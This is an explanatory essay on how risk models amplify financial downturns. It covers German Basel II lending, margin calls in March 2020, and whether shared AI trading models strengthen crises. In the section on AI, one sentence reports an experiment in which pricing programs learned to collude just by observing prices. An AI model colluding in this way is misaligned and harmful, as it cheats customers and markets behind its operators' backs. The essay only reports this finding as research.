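Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Banks that wanted to use the IRB approach needed approval for the model behind each loan portfolio, such as all loans to firms in one industry, and the process could take five years. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, these banks still had many loans with fixed risk weights. A firm that borrowed from two of them could have one loan whose capital charge rose with the firm's estimated risk and another whose charge stayed the same.

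Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2016), in *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*, compared internal ratings-based (IRB) loans with fixed-charge loans to the same firms. After Lehman's failure, capital charges on IRB loans rose by about 0.5 percentage points. Banks then cut IRB loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than fixed-charge loans.

The result depends on two controls, one for the firm and one for the bank. Suppose a machine-tool maker owes €10 million to each of two banks. Bank A's loan is under the IRB approach and falls by 9%, while Bank B's has a fixed risk weight and falls by 5%. The firm control compares loans to the same firm. If the firm wanted less credit because it had fewer orders, both loans would normally shrink, so weak demand doesn't explain the four-point gap. But Bank A may have cut all its lending more than Bank B, perhaps because it lost more in the financial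 crisis. The bank control checks this using the two banks' other loans. If Bank A cut those by two points more than Bank B, only the remaining two points count as an effect of the capital rules.

The bank control may remove part of the rules' effect. If higher charges on IRB loans leave Bank A short of capital and it also cuts its fixed-weight loans, the calculation attributes those cuts to the bank rather than to the rules.

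An earlier draft of the study, *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2013), covers 182,966 loans from 1,825 banks, 41 of which used the IRB approach for at least some loans. The average PD rose from 4.1% before the crisis to 7.8% afterwards, although these averages may include loans already in default, which have a PD of 100%. The average risk weight of IRB loans rose from 43.7% to 50.4%. With a capital requirement of 8%, a €100 loan then needed €4.03 of capital instead of €3.50, an increase of 15%, as in the earlier example of the bank that has to shrink.

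So the first link held: estimates rose as conditions worsened. German banks used point-in-time models, however, and through-the-cycle estimates would have risen less.

For the second link, the draft makes three comparisons, each between loans to the same firm.

| Comparison | Firms | Extra fall in lending |
|---|---|---|
| IRB banks and fixed-weight banks, all loans | 20,740 | 3.1% |
| IRB banks and fixed-weight banks, fixed-weight loans only | 10,496 | 3.0%, not statistically significant |
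| IRB loans and fixed-weight loans, both from IRB banks | 7,159 | 2.1% to 3.9% |

If the capital rules caused the extra fall in the first row, there should be no gap in the second. The second-row gap is not statistically significant, and Behn and colleagues take this as confirmation. But the estimate is almost the same as in the first row, only less precise, so IRB banks may well have cut all their lending more than fixed-weight banks did. The third row is more convincing because it leaves out the fixed-weight banks. With the bank control, its gap is 2.1% and significant only at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard.

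Banks first moved the portfolios in industries where they already lent a lot, because they had enough data there to build a model. They had submitted the order to the regulator in 2006, so they couldn't change it when the crisis came. If anything, banks cut lending slightly less in the industries they knew best, which would make the effect of the rules look smaller than it was.

Other details in the 2013 draft point to capital as the cause. IRB banks with little equity cut their IRB loans more than other IRB banks, and firms with low profits before the crisis, whose PDs were likely to rise most, lost more credit. The average risk weight peaked in mid-2009 and then fell because banks had shed the loans whose risk weights had risen most. For an unchanged set of loans, the average would have kept rising. Kashyap and Stein had kept their set of companies fixed to avoid this distortion.

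### Borrowing from someone else

A 2014 version of *Pro-cyclical capital regulation and lending* concludes that firms did not replace lost IRB loans by borrowing from banks with fixed weights. Behn and colleagues report that the effect on firms' total borrowing was even larger than on single loans. This was because banks cut their biggest IRB loans most. The 2013 draft estimates that total borrowing fell by 5 to 10% more at firms with only IRB loans than at firms with only fixed-weight loans, though later versions may have revised this figure.

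This evidence is weaker than the evidence on single loans. Each firm has only one total, so the researchers could not compare two loans to the same firm, and firms with many IRB loans may have wanted less credit. To reduce this problem, the researchers also report results in the draft for only those firms that had both kinds of loan from IRB banks. Among these, a firm with 82% of such loans under the IRB approach lost 4.5% more of its total borrowing than a firm with 43%.

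### Large companies in 2020

Governments guaranteed many bank loans during the pandemic, which makes it hard to tell how capital rules affected lending. *Lending in a Crisis under Model-Based Regulation* (Fiordelisi, Fusi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem by studying only very large loans from euro-area banks, generally above €300 million or a tenth of the bank's core capital. In the second quarter of 2020, guarantees covered less than 1% of credit in loans above €250 million.

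Risk estimates again rose faster under the IRB approach. Depending on the method, PDs for companies rose by about 19–29% more at IRB banks than at fixed-weight banks, and by about 56–83% more when small and medium-sized companies were left out.

Fiordelisi and colleagues measured the effect on lending by comparing IRB banks with each other. They classed a bank as thinly capitalised if it was among the 25% of banks with the least capital above the minimum at the end of 2019. In the second and third quarters of 2020, credit from these banks grew by 4.5 to 5.3 percentage points less than credit to the same companies from other IRB banks. For loans and securities alone, the gap was 5.9 to 6.7 points. These are gaps in quarterly growth, so the first adds up to roughly 9–10% over the two quarters.

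Among fixed-weight banks, thin capital made no measurable difference. The main estimates are all within 0.2 points of zero and precise enough to rule out a gap of more than about 2.5 points. This makes them a much stronger check than the second comparison in the German study. If thin capital alone had caused the cuts, thinly capitalised banks with fixed weights should have made them too. But the two groups of banks also differ in other ways, as fixed-weight banks are smaller and rely more on deposits.

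The thinly capitalised banks were not about to breach the minimum capital requirement. Across the loans in the sample, their capital exceeded it by an average of 6.9% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 10.0% for the other IRB banks. Some of this excess had to cover required buffers, although supervisors relaxed some of those in 2020. The cuts therefore look more like attempts to protect a buffer, as in Heid's model, than like the forced shrinking in the earlier example.

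They also mainly affected companies in trouble. In the industries that the pandemic hit hardest, such as hotels, transport and construction, the gap between thinly capitalised and other IRB banks was 7.7 points wider than elsewhere. Outside these industries, the gap was only 1.3 points and not significant.

Loan figures may overstate how much credit companies lost. Fiordelisi and colleagues compared the credit that IRB banks and fixed-weight banks gave to the same companies. Growth in loans and securities was 11 to 13 points lower at the IRB banks, but growth in loan commitments, which are promises to lend later, was 16 to 21 points higher. Commitments use less capital until the company draws on them.

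### Estimating losses for a bad year

A bank's capital requirement jumps less in a recession if the bank already assumes recession-level losses on defaulted loans. Suppose its loss given default (LGD) is 40% in normal times and 50% in a recession, when it recovers less from those loans. The higher figure is its downturn LGD. For a 2.5-year loan to a large company with a PD of 1%, the bank needs about €6.60 of capital per €100 at an LGD of 40% and €8.20 at 50%. If it uses 50% from the start, it already holds the extra €1.60 when recoveries fall.

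Between 2016 and 2020, the European Central Bank inspected banks' models and graded the problems it found. Fiordelisi and colleagues used these confidential grades to identify IRB banks with severe problems in their downturn LGD estimates. The gap in quarterly credit growth between thinly capitalised and better-capitalised banks was 7 to 8 points wider in this group than among the rest.

They describe this as an extra cut by thinly capitalised banks with poor estimates, but their results allow a more detailed comparison. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in quarterly growth of loans and securities after the pandemic began, relative to well-capitalised banks without severe problems. The figures come from the version with the most controls.

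| | No severe problems | Severe problems |
|---|---|---|
| Well-capitalised banks | 0 | +5.7 |
| Thinly capitalised banks | −1.0 | −2.7 |

Thin capital made little difference to lending at banks without severe problems, which supports the case for careful downturn estimates. Among banks with severe problems, thinly capitalised ones grew their lending 8.4 points less than well-capitalised ones, but mostly because the well-capitalised ones grew theirs more than well-capitalised banks without severe problems did. Thinly capitalised banks with severe problems grew their lending only 1.7 points less than thinly capitalised banks without them. Correcting the estimates might therefore have preserved much less lending than the 7 to 8 points suggest.

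### Good rankings, low estimates

The models behind these lending cuts were accurate in one sense but not the other. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared the PDs that 45 German IRB banks reported between 2008 and 2012 with actual defaults over the following year. Banks also had to report PDs for loans that were still waiting for approval and had fixed risk weights, so the paper could compare two kinds of estimate from the same banks.

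| | IRB loans | Fixed-weight loans |
|---|---|---|
| Average PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% and 3.0% | 1.9% and 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The models for IRB loans ranked borrowers better, but their calibration was worse. The PDs of IRB loans were below the actual default rate in all five years. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans.

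The severity of the recession can't fully explain why banks' estimates were too low in 2008, because the same banks made no such error for their fixed-weight loans. For the same firm in the same year, banks reported PDs that were 22–29% lower when the PD affected their capital requirement. The underestimation was greatest where it saved the most capital, and thinly capitalised banks reported lower PDs than other banks for the same firm. Banks also charged higher interest on IRB loans, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. Behn, Haselmann and Vig don't accuse the banks of fraud, and they found no drop in the PDs of existing loans when a portfolio moved to the IRB approach. The underestimation was worse among loans made after the reform. For IRB loans made in the first year after the reform, PDs understated actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and by one point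 more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it.

The feedback could also have made the PDs look too low afterwards, as it did at the furniture makers' bank. Banks cut IRB loans more than fixed-weight loans, and if those cuts caused defaults, they could account for part of the slightly higher default rate on IRB loans. But the feedback can't explain why two banks estimated different PDs for the same firm, and most of the difference between the two groups of loans comes from lower estimates rather than more defaults.

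A model can amplify a downturn even if its estimates are too low. Suppose the true PD of a large company rises from 1% to 2% in a recession, but the bank's model always puts it at three-quarters of the true figure.

| Model | Capital before, per €100 | Capital in the recession | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (PD rises from 1% to 2%) | €7.40 | €9.20 | €1.80 |
| Too low (PD rises from 0.75% to 1.5%) | €6.60 | €8.40 | €1.80 |

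The bank with the inaccurate model needs just as much extra capital in the recession. It also starts with less capital, unless it voluntarily holds more than the rules require. Amplification through capital rules therefore depends much more on how much the estimates change than on whether they are accurate.

Low estimates may also have enlarged the earlier expansion. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that after the reform, banks that adopted the IRB approach increased lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to firms with low PDs. Some of the lending cuts after Lehman failed may have reversed this growth. Lending that rises faster before a slump and falls faster during it is still procyclical, but some of the lost credit might not have existed under fixed risk weights.

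### What happened to the borrowers

The third link is that tighter credit made outcomes worse. Fiordelisi and colleagues followed the borrowers in their sample until 2024. They classed a company's credit as restricted if its total loans grew by less than the median between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2020. Profits at companies with restricted credit, as a percentage of assets, later fell by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points relative to other companies. Three of the four estimates were statistically significant.

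Banks may have lent less to these companies because they expected them to do badly, so a lack of credit may not have caused the fall in profits. If the capital rules caused it, profits should have fallen further at restricted companies whose main lender was a thinly capitalised IRB bank. Fiordelisi and colleagues found no significant extra fall at these companies, and their estimates suggest a smaller fall, by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

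The results for investment are hard to interpret. Among companies whose main lender was thinly capitalised, tangible assets, such as buildings and machinery, changed by nearly the same amount whether or not credit was restricted. Among other companies, those with restricted credit ended up with about 57% more tangible assets relative to the unrestricted ones, the opposite of what a credit shortage should cause. Fiordelisi and colleagues conclude from the difference between these results that credit cuts by thinly capitalised banks held back investment in tangible assets and led companies to hold more cash and other short-term assets. But they found a similar shift among companies that received more credit from well-capitalised banks, so a shortage of credit can't be the whole explanation.

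These companies had average tangible assets of about €27 billion, so they are also a poor guide to what happens to small firms. Companies of that size can often sell bonds or borrow from several banks, while the furniture maker depends on one credit line to buy timber. Profits and investment also don't measure defaults, because a firm can lose some profit and still repay its loans.

The evidence that credit cuts can do harm is better when their cause lies outside the borrowers' economy. The 2013 draft cites research by Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren on Japanese banks that lost capital in the 1990s and cut their lending in the United States. The cuts reduced US economic activity, and weak American borrowers could not have caused the losses in Japan. This supports the third link for bank lending in general, but the shock came from losses in Japan, not from a risk model. The most direct evidence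 on defaults is still Duarte and Fonseca's study of credit scores, in which lower scores led to more defaults only among consumers with earlier negative marks.

The German reform offers a way to test the link for firms. By 2006, banks had planned the order in which their portfolios would move to IRB rules, so the share of a firm's loans under those rules in 2008 was partly an accident of that order. Researchers could compare the later default rates of similar firms with high and low shares. The 2013 draft used such a comparison to study firms' borrowing and interest rates, but not their defaults.

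### Whether the next estimates rose

The fourth link should be the easiest to observe because the rules require it. German banks had to check their approved models every year and adjust them if the estimates did not match actual defaults. Yet the PDs of IRB loans stayed below default rates for five years. If banks refit their models after the bad results of 2008 and 2009, the new estimates were still too low, even though the default rate was falling after early 2009.

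The PDs of fixed-weight loans behaved more like those of the retrained model in the earlier example. They roughly matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high in each of the next four years, as one would expect if banks based them on past data and the economy then recovered. But these PDs did not determine how much capital the banks needed, so the lag could not have tightened lending through the capital rules. The lag also doesn't show that earlier credit cuts caused any of the defaults in the data.

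The timing of updates weakens the link further. According to Behn, Haselmann and Vig, banks usually changed a firm's reported PD only when they made it a new loan. Banks might therefore have kept an old estimate for years if a firm lost its credit in the slump, while firms that could still borrow got updated estimates first.

The 2020 study covers bank lending only until the third quarter of that year, too early for most defaults to have affected the models. Several European governments had also suspended insolvencies, so some firms that would otherwise have failed did not appear in the data as failures.

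## Volatility models, margin calls and forced selling

A lender has to wait months or years for defaults before it can refit a credit model, but many risk models at trading firms update daily with new prices. A price fall can therefore raise the volatility estimate, force a sale and lower the price again within a few days.

Most of these models estimate volatility, the typical size of price changes. Analysts usually measure it as the standard deviation of daily returns, often with a moving average that gives recent days more weight than older ones. From volatility they calculate value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a position should exceed only with a given small probability over a given period. If returns follow the normal distribution, the loss is greater than 2.33 times the volatility on one day in a hundred, so the one-day VaR at that level is

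VaR = 2.33 × volatility × position

A trading firm, its lenders or its regulator may require VaR to stay below the firm's equity. This rule also limits leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, and the limit tightens as markets become more volatile.

### A fund that has to sell

Suppose a fund has equity of €10 million and its one-day 99% VaR may not exceed that amount. Most real limits are stricter, since this one lets the fund lose everything on one day in a hundred. At a daily volatility of 2%, the fund can hold at most €10 million/(2.33 × 0.02), or about €215 million, and it holds that much. The price then swings for a few days and ends where it began. The fund has lost nothing, but measured volatility has risen to 3%, which lowers the largest allowed position to €143 million. The fund has to sell €72 million, a third of its holdings.

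The next round depends on how far the sale moves the price. One fund would hardly move a large market, but many funds may have the same limit and sell together. The table shows the next round for this fund if the price falls by 4% or by 1%. The calculation gives the latest day a weight of 10% in the moving average and leaves out any loss on the part the fund has sold.

| | Price falls by 4% | Price falls by 1% |
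|---|---|---|
| Equity | €4.3 million | €8.6 million |
| Measured volatility | 3.11% | 2.86% |
| Position held | €137 million | €142 million |
| Largest allowed position | €59 million | €128 million |
| Next forced sale | €78 million | €13 million |

The second sale is larger than the first after the 4% fall, but after the 1% fall the selling starts to die out. Measured volatility then declines, because a moving average rises only when the latest price change is larger than usual.

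The risk model triggered the first sale, but the fund had to make most of the second, after the 4% fall, because losses had cut its equity and so raised its leverage. If measured volatility had stayed at 3%, the fund would still have had to sell €76 million of the €78 million.

### Endogenous risk

In this example no news arrives after the first few days, and the price keeps falling only because funds are selling. Economists call this endogenous risk, meaning price swings that market participants cause by responding to measured risk. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, compare it to the wobble of the Millennium Bridge in London. A gust of wind moved the bridge slightly, and the pedestrians all adjusted their footing in the same way, which pushed the bridge further and kept it swaying after the wind had dropped.

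Danielsson and Shin were among the seven academics who criticised the Basel II proposals in 2001, and this later work turns their argument into a model with two groups of investors. Financial institutions want the highest expected profit, but their VaR may not exceed their capital. Value investors buy more when the price falls, and random shocks to their demand represent news. Because the institutions don't otherwise mind risk, any amplification has to come from the VaR limit.

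The institutions also forecast volatility correctly. Their forecast determines how much they hold, their trades affect volatility, and the model solves for the forecast that comes true, which makes it a stable point. The solution is

volatility = volatility from news alone × x × e^(−x) × Ei(x)

Here x is the size of the value investors relative to the institutions' capital, and Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function. The table applies the formula to the values Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand chose for their charts. They matched these values only roughly to risky shares.

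| Institutions' capital | Annual volatility |
|---|---|
| 19 | 13% |
| 12 | 30% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 0 | 40% |

As capital falls from 19 to 4, volatility more than quadruples, although the flow of news has not changed. When capital reaches zero, no institutions are left to sell assets, so the only remaining volatility is the 40% caused by news.

Under a value-at-risk (VaR) limit, institutions with plenty of capital buy when the price falls, which steadies the market. Those with little capital have to sell, because the fall reduces their capital while their VaR rises. The limit therefore makes markets calmer in good times but worsens downturns. In one simulation, the price rose further and then crashed further than it did under the same shocks without the institutions. Unrelated assets may also fall together because the same institutions are selling them.

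In this model, institutions amplify shocks when capital is low, even without the fourth link. They never learn from past prices and their forecasts are always right, so a more accurate risk model would not help.

Real risk models are less accurate. According to Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, most assume that traders can't influence prices, so they underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in crises. In an earlier simulation, *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004), VaR limits lowered average prices and raised volatility. But Zigrand and Danielsson (2001) found in *What happens when you regulate risk?* that the limits also make one form of systemic crisis less likely, even though they deepen price falls.

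### Booms and crashes from a moving average

Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015), in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, restore the fourth link by having a bank estimate volatility from past prices. The bank represents all investors who adjust their leverage to measured risk. It trades a single risky asset with a fund that doesn't borrow. The fund buys when the price is below a fixed fundamental value and sells when it is above, with some random variation.

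Every five weeks or so, the bank updates its estimate of the variance, which is the square of volatility:

new variance = 0.95 × old variance + 0.05 × (latest return)²

In the model of Aymanns and colleagues, a bank estimates volatility from past returns. The weight it gives each return falls by almost two-thirds over two years, a rate they took from industry practice. The bank then sets its target leverage in inverse proportion to this estimate, as a VaR limit implies, and borrows or sells assets to reach it.

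After a crash, measured volatility is high and the bank holds little of the asset. As the crash fades from the average, measured volatility falls and the bank borrows to buy more. Its buying raises the price slowly and smoothly, so each new return is smaller than the average and lowers measured volatility further.

This makes the market fragile, because the limit is most sensitive to changes in volatility when volatility is low. For the fund with €10 million in equity, a rise in volatility from 3% to 3.5% lowers the largest allowed position by €20 million, while a rise from 1% to 1.5% lowers it by €143 million. At some point in the boom, a slight rise in measured volatility forces a large sale, and more sales follow as the price drops. The crash ends when the price is low enough for the fund without debt to buy heavily. By then measured volatility is high, and the cycle begins again.

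The cycle repeats about every 15 years even without outside shocks, and about every ten years with them. It does not occur if the bank is too small to affect the price.

The pattern looks like the long calm before 2007 and the crisis that followed. US securities dealers raised their leverage for years while expected volatility fell, then halved it within one quarter during the crisis. But the resemblance is weak evidence for the model, because Aymanns and colleagues chose the bank's size and appetite for risk so that the price would roughly halve in a crash and the cycle would last about ten years. Even then, the simulated bank had leverage of about 6, while real banks typically had about 20. Aymanns and colleagues call the model a cautionary tale and don't claim that it explains the crisis.

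A short memory generally makes the swings worse. *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* (2017) simulates a market of many traders and finds that waves of forced selling are more likely when investors measure volatility over a short period. *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (2014), which uses an earlier version of the bank model, finds that lengthening the memory makes prices more stable up to a point and then less stable. Aymanns and Farmer don't fully understand why, but they suspect that the longest memories interact with the speed at which the other investor trades. In *When panic makes you blind* (2018), a longer memory helps only if capital limits are fairly strict. Under loose limits, leverage swings widely however long the memory is.

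A small bank is still right to follow measured volatility. Aymanns and colleagues held average leverage constant and compared rules to find which gave the smallest extreme losses. The VaR rule was best when the bank was tiny and outside volatility came in long bursts, because recent volatility then predicted near-future volatility well. When the bank was about a quarter the size of the fund, it did best by keeping its leverage nearly constant. A risk manager who considers only one small firm may therefore choose a rule that harms the market once many firms adopt it.

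### The margin calls of March 2020

Clearing houses provide better evidence of how real models respond to a shock. A clearing house, also called a central counterparty, stands between the two sides of a trade and bears the loss if either side defaults. It protects itself by collecting two kinds of payment. Variation margin covers losses that have already happened, and in derivatives markets the clearing house passes it on to the traders who gained. Initial margin is collateral that a trader deposits against losses that might arise while the clearing house closes the trader's positions after a default. Clearing houses calculate initial margin with VaR or similar models, so it normally rises with volatility.

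Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand had warned that moving more derivatives trading to clearing houses might strengthen the feedback, because margin calls can force sales in a falling market. The pandemic provided a test in March 2020, when the main American and European share indices fell to more than 30% below their recent peaks. The Basel Committee (BCBS), the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) and the securities regulators' organisation IOSCO studied the effect on margins. Their *Review of margining practices* (2022) found that initial margin at clearing houses rose by about $300 billion between the end of February and the middle of March.

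| Market | Rise in initial margin |
|---|---|
| Shares | More than 300% |
| Derivatives traded on exchanges, such as futures | 62% |
| Interest rate swaps and currency contracts traded off exchanges | About 20% |
| All markets | About 40% |

Exchange-traded derivatives accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total increase. Some of the largest clearing houses raised their requirements by more than 50% within five days. Variation margin calls also jumped, from about $25 billion a day in February to $140 billion on 9 March, but much of that money moved from one group of traders to another. Initial margin stays with the clearing house, so raising it leaves traders as a group with less cash and fewer safe assets.

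The increase in margin could have come from the models or from traders taking larger positions. To find out, clearing houses recalculated margin each day for the positions traders held at the start of March. Margin on these fixed positions rose about as much as actual margin, so most of the increase came from higher volatility and the models' response to it. Heavier trading also contributed in early March.

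The fixed-position test does not show how much margin a less responsive model would have required. Trades that don't go through a clearing house offer a rough comparison. Most banks calculate initial margin on these trades with the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM), which by design reacts slowly to volatility. The initial margin that regulators require on them rose only 7%, from an average of $47.5 billion in February to $50.7 billion in March. The products differ, but volatility in the main underlying markets was similar, so responsive models probably explain much of the gap between 7% and 40%.

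In March 2020, volatility estimates rose and margin requirements rose with them, so the first two links were strong. Margins generally rose by a smaller percentage than the volatility of the main prices behind them, so by this simple measure the models did not raise margins too much.

The third link is much less certain. Clients of clearing members sold more assets to meet margin calls in March than in February, but they met their largest calls from cash deposits nearly three-quarters of the time. More than half said that centrally cleared derivatives had not increased their need for cash. The review concludes that margin calls were not the main cause of the rush for cash, and that clients generally avoided fire sales, partly because central banks supported the funding markets. More clients might have had to sell without that support, so the result is hard to interpret.

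### The cost of reacting slowly

If a model reacts slowly when volatility rises, traders face fewer margin calls, but the clearing house is more likely to hold too little margin to cover their losses. Suppose a clearing house sets margin at 2.33 times daily volatility. With volatility of 2%, it holds €4.66 against a €100 position, and losses exceed this margin on one day in a hundred. If volatility rises to 3% and the margin stays the same, losses exceed it on about six days in a hundred.

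Much the same happened to traders who relied on SIMM. According to the review, one-day price changes exceeded the margin in less than 1% of cases in February 2020 and in more than 5% in March. The average shortfall rose from under $5 million to over $100 million. These shortfalls would have become actual losses only if the other side had defaulted.

Fast models did not always raise margins enough either. Several clearing houses for exchange-traded derivatives had large shortfalls even though they had more than doubled their margins. At most clearing houses, the shortfalls were small compared with the default fund, a reserve to which all members contribute. But if a defaulting trader's losses exhaust both the margin and the fund, the clearing house itself can fail, which would do far more damage than a margin call. Many clearing houses therefore try to limit jumps in margins in advance, for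 example by setting a minimum margin for calm periods.

### Selling without a risk model

Leverage can force sales even if nobody estimates volatility. The fund in the worked example would have sold nearly as much in the second round under a fixed leverage limit. *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (2013) argues that the cycle depends crucially on some investors being more optimistic or more willing to borrow than others. It also argues that risk rules contribute to the cycle by letting these investors borrow heavily when volatility is low. When volatility rises, the rules force them to sell and prevent the next group of buyers from borrowing enough to replace them.

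Fear and a shortage of cash could also plausibly explain the selling in March 2020. Businesses were closing around the world, so investors had good reason to sell whatever their models estimated. Investors withdrew large sums from some money market funds, and some leveraged investors sold large holdings of US government bonds, which people usually buy in a crisis.

To isolate the effect of risk models, researchers would need a comparison like the one between German loans to the same firm. They could compare two traders who held the same asset and had lost similar amounts, one with a limit tied to recent volatility and the other with a fixed limit. If the trader with the volatility-based limit sold more, the model would be the likely reason. Most figures in the review are totals for whole markets or groups of clients, which don't allow this comparison.

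The stock market crash of October 1987 is a clearer case of selling by formula. Many funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells shares as their price falls. In the widely accepted account, which Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand repeat, these sales pushed prices down and triggered more sales, and this feedback was central to the crash. But the strategy responds directly to falling prices, so the feedback can occur even if nobody updates an estimate of risk.

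## Whether shared AI models strengthen the feedback

In 1987, many funds followed the same simple rule, portfolio insurance. Banks and funds are now starting to let AI systems make similar decisions, and many of these systems rely on models from the same few developers. Warnings about this tend to combine three separate claims: that AI reacts faster than people, that AI systems resemble one another, and that they learn from prices they have moved.

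### Speed, similarity and learning

Faster reaction shortens each round of the feedback without necessarily making it stronger. If the bank in the earlier default example retrained ten times as often, defaults would peak slightly higher, but the total number of extra defaults over the slump and its aftermath would stay the same. Speed does more harm when the downturn moves faster than help can arrive. For example, a buyer who needs a day to raise money can't halt a price fall that lasts an hour.

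Fast trading has already caused sudden falls, such as the American "flash crash" of May 2010. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a study by the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) note that prices have so far recovered quickly after such crashes and few institutions have suffered, but worry that AI could spread the same speed to parts of the financial system that now react more slowly.

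Similar models strengthen the third link, in which tightening worsens the outcome. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 20% of sound firms. A sound firm has a 0.8% chance of being rejected by all three if their errors are independent, but a 20% chance if they use the same model and data. In a crisis, though, a shared model strengthens this link only if it is responsive. Margins under SIMM, a shared margin model, rose only slightly in March 2020.

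The fourth link is learning from prices that AI systems' own trades have moved. If a system's selling lowers a price and its developer retrains it on that fall, its next forecast will probably be more pessimistic. As with credit models, some of this can happen without retraining if the system uses recent prices as inputs.

### To run or to stay

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a game to study speed and similarity. After a shock, each investor chooses either to stay or to run, which means selling or withdrawing money. Running pays nothing. Suppose staying costs 4 and brings in 10 if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, so a system with a resilience of 30% can survive if up to 30% of them run.

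Investors see only a noisy estimate of resilience and have to guess what the others will do. In equilibrium, an investor who is undecided between staying and running treats every possible share of investors running as equally likely. If resilience is 30%, they would give the system a 30% chance of surviving, so staying would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 on average. Staying breaks even at a resilience of 4/10, or 40%, which is the threshold below which a crisis occurs.

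Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI usually gives investors more precise estimates. Greater precision does not move the threshold, but it makes investors' behaviour more uniform. The table compares estimates with errors of up to 10 percentage points to estimates with errors of up to one point, assuming all errors within each range are equally likely.

| Resilience | Investors who run, imprecise estimates | Investors who run, precise estimates | Crisis |
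|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15% | 0% | No |
| 35% | 65% | 100% | Yes |

AI systems often have similar designs, and they also draw on common data because vendors such as Bloomberg and S&P Global supply the same figures to many institutions. When public information is precise relative to investors' private information, the threshold may no longer be unique. The same financial system may then remain stable or suffer a run, depending on what investors expect of each other. Coordination does not require communication. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which pricing programs learned to collude just by observing the same prices.

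To model speed, they assume that AI investors always get out in time and that human investors succeed only with probability p. If a share µ of investors use AI, the threshold becomes

threshold = (cost of staying / gain if no crisis) × [(1 − µ) × p + µ]

With the same costs as before and p = 0.5, the threshold is 20% if all investors are human, 30% if half use AI and 40% if all do. A system with a resilience of 25% would therefore survive in the first case and fail in the other two. The threshold rises with AI use because only money that leaves weakens the system. When half of the human investors who try to leave are too slow, a run does less damage and staying is safer.

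The formula depends on how quickly investors can leave, whatever technology they use. A phone app that lets depositors withdraw immediately raises the threshold in the same way. If people are already nearly as fast as AI, AI adds little.

### When AI would calm a crisis

In the table, 15% of investors would have run needlessly from a sound system, and precise estimates keep them from doing so. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to absorb minor shocks and amplify severe ones, so that markets swing less from day to day but have worse extremes. The calming effect requires that the system be stronger than the threshold, that AI estimates be better, and that investors' information vary enough that no single signal sets off a run. Central banks can also help by preparing to step in, since an AI system that predicts they will do so at a certain price has no reason to join a run that pays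 only if the price falls further.

Their own argument casts doubt on the second condition. They point out that each crisis unfolds differently and that past data can't show how future officials will react, so AI may be least reliable when the decision matters most. Investors would then have worse estimates in a crisis, which would reverse the first effect: runs would be less complete, but more people would run from systems that are sound. Similarity between AI systems would also matter more, because those that learned from the same history would tend to make the same mistake.

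The game consists of a single decision, so nobody retrains a model and one run doesn't affect the forecasts made before the next. It clearly shows how speed and similarity could cause a crisis, but it doesn't cover the fourth link or include estimates of µ or p for real markets.

### A multiplier for markets with AI traders

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, add feedback and try to measure it. In their model, investors who use AI receive estimates of an asset's value that contain a shared error. If the error is pessimistic, they all sell, the price falls, and the low price reduces the asset's real value. A company with a falling share price may, for instance, have to pay more to borrow. The strength of this loop is

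r = φρβ / λ′

The four terms are:

- φ, the share of institutions that use AI, which Meng and Chen put at 0.70.
- ρ, the similarity of AI systems' estimates, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. They put it at about 0.60.
- β, the part of any gap between price and value that passes into the value itself. They put it at 0.28, so if a share worth €100 trades at €90, its value falls to €97.20.
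- λ′, the price impact, or how far an order of a given size moves the price.

A first loss of 1 leads to a second loss of r, a third loss of r² and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r). This has the same form as the multiplier for excess defaults, with r in place of b. Meng and Chen estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54. At those values, the worst losses are 18–54% larger than they would be without AI.

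If ρ or β is zero, there is no amplification. When β is zero, similar traders still make prices noisier, but the noise doesn't set off further rounds. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, but such random differences between AI systems offer little protection because they average out across many traders, while the shared error remains.

Suppose r is 0.25, so the worst losses are 33% larger. If the share of institutions that use AI rises from 70% to 90% and price impact stays the same, that figure rises to 47%. In the model, though, price impact falls as more investors use AI, because market makers can partly predict their orders. This takes the figure to about 51% if the shared error is as large as the normal swings in the asset's value.

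That last step is hard to accept because price impact is in the denominator, so the formula gives the largest multiplier to a market in which trades hardly move prices. But the sales of the fund with a value-at-risk limit did more damage the more they moved the price. Meng and Chen describe the fall in price impact as a loss of market depth, but they also define price impact as the inverse of depth, so a fall should mean a deeper market. In their simulations, price impact rises with recent volatility, which by their formula would make r smaller in a crisis.

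The estimate of r also needs a value for price impact. The other three terms multiply to about 0.118, so the range from 0.15 to 0.35 implies a price impact between 0.34 and 0.78. The main text gives no estimate of price impact, and its size depends on the unit used to measure trades.

### What quarterly holdings can show

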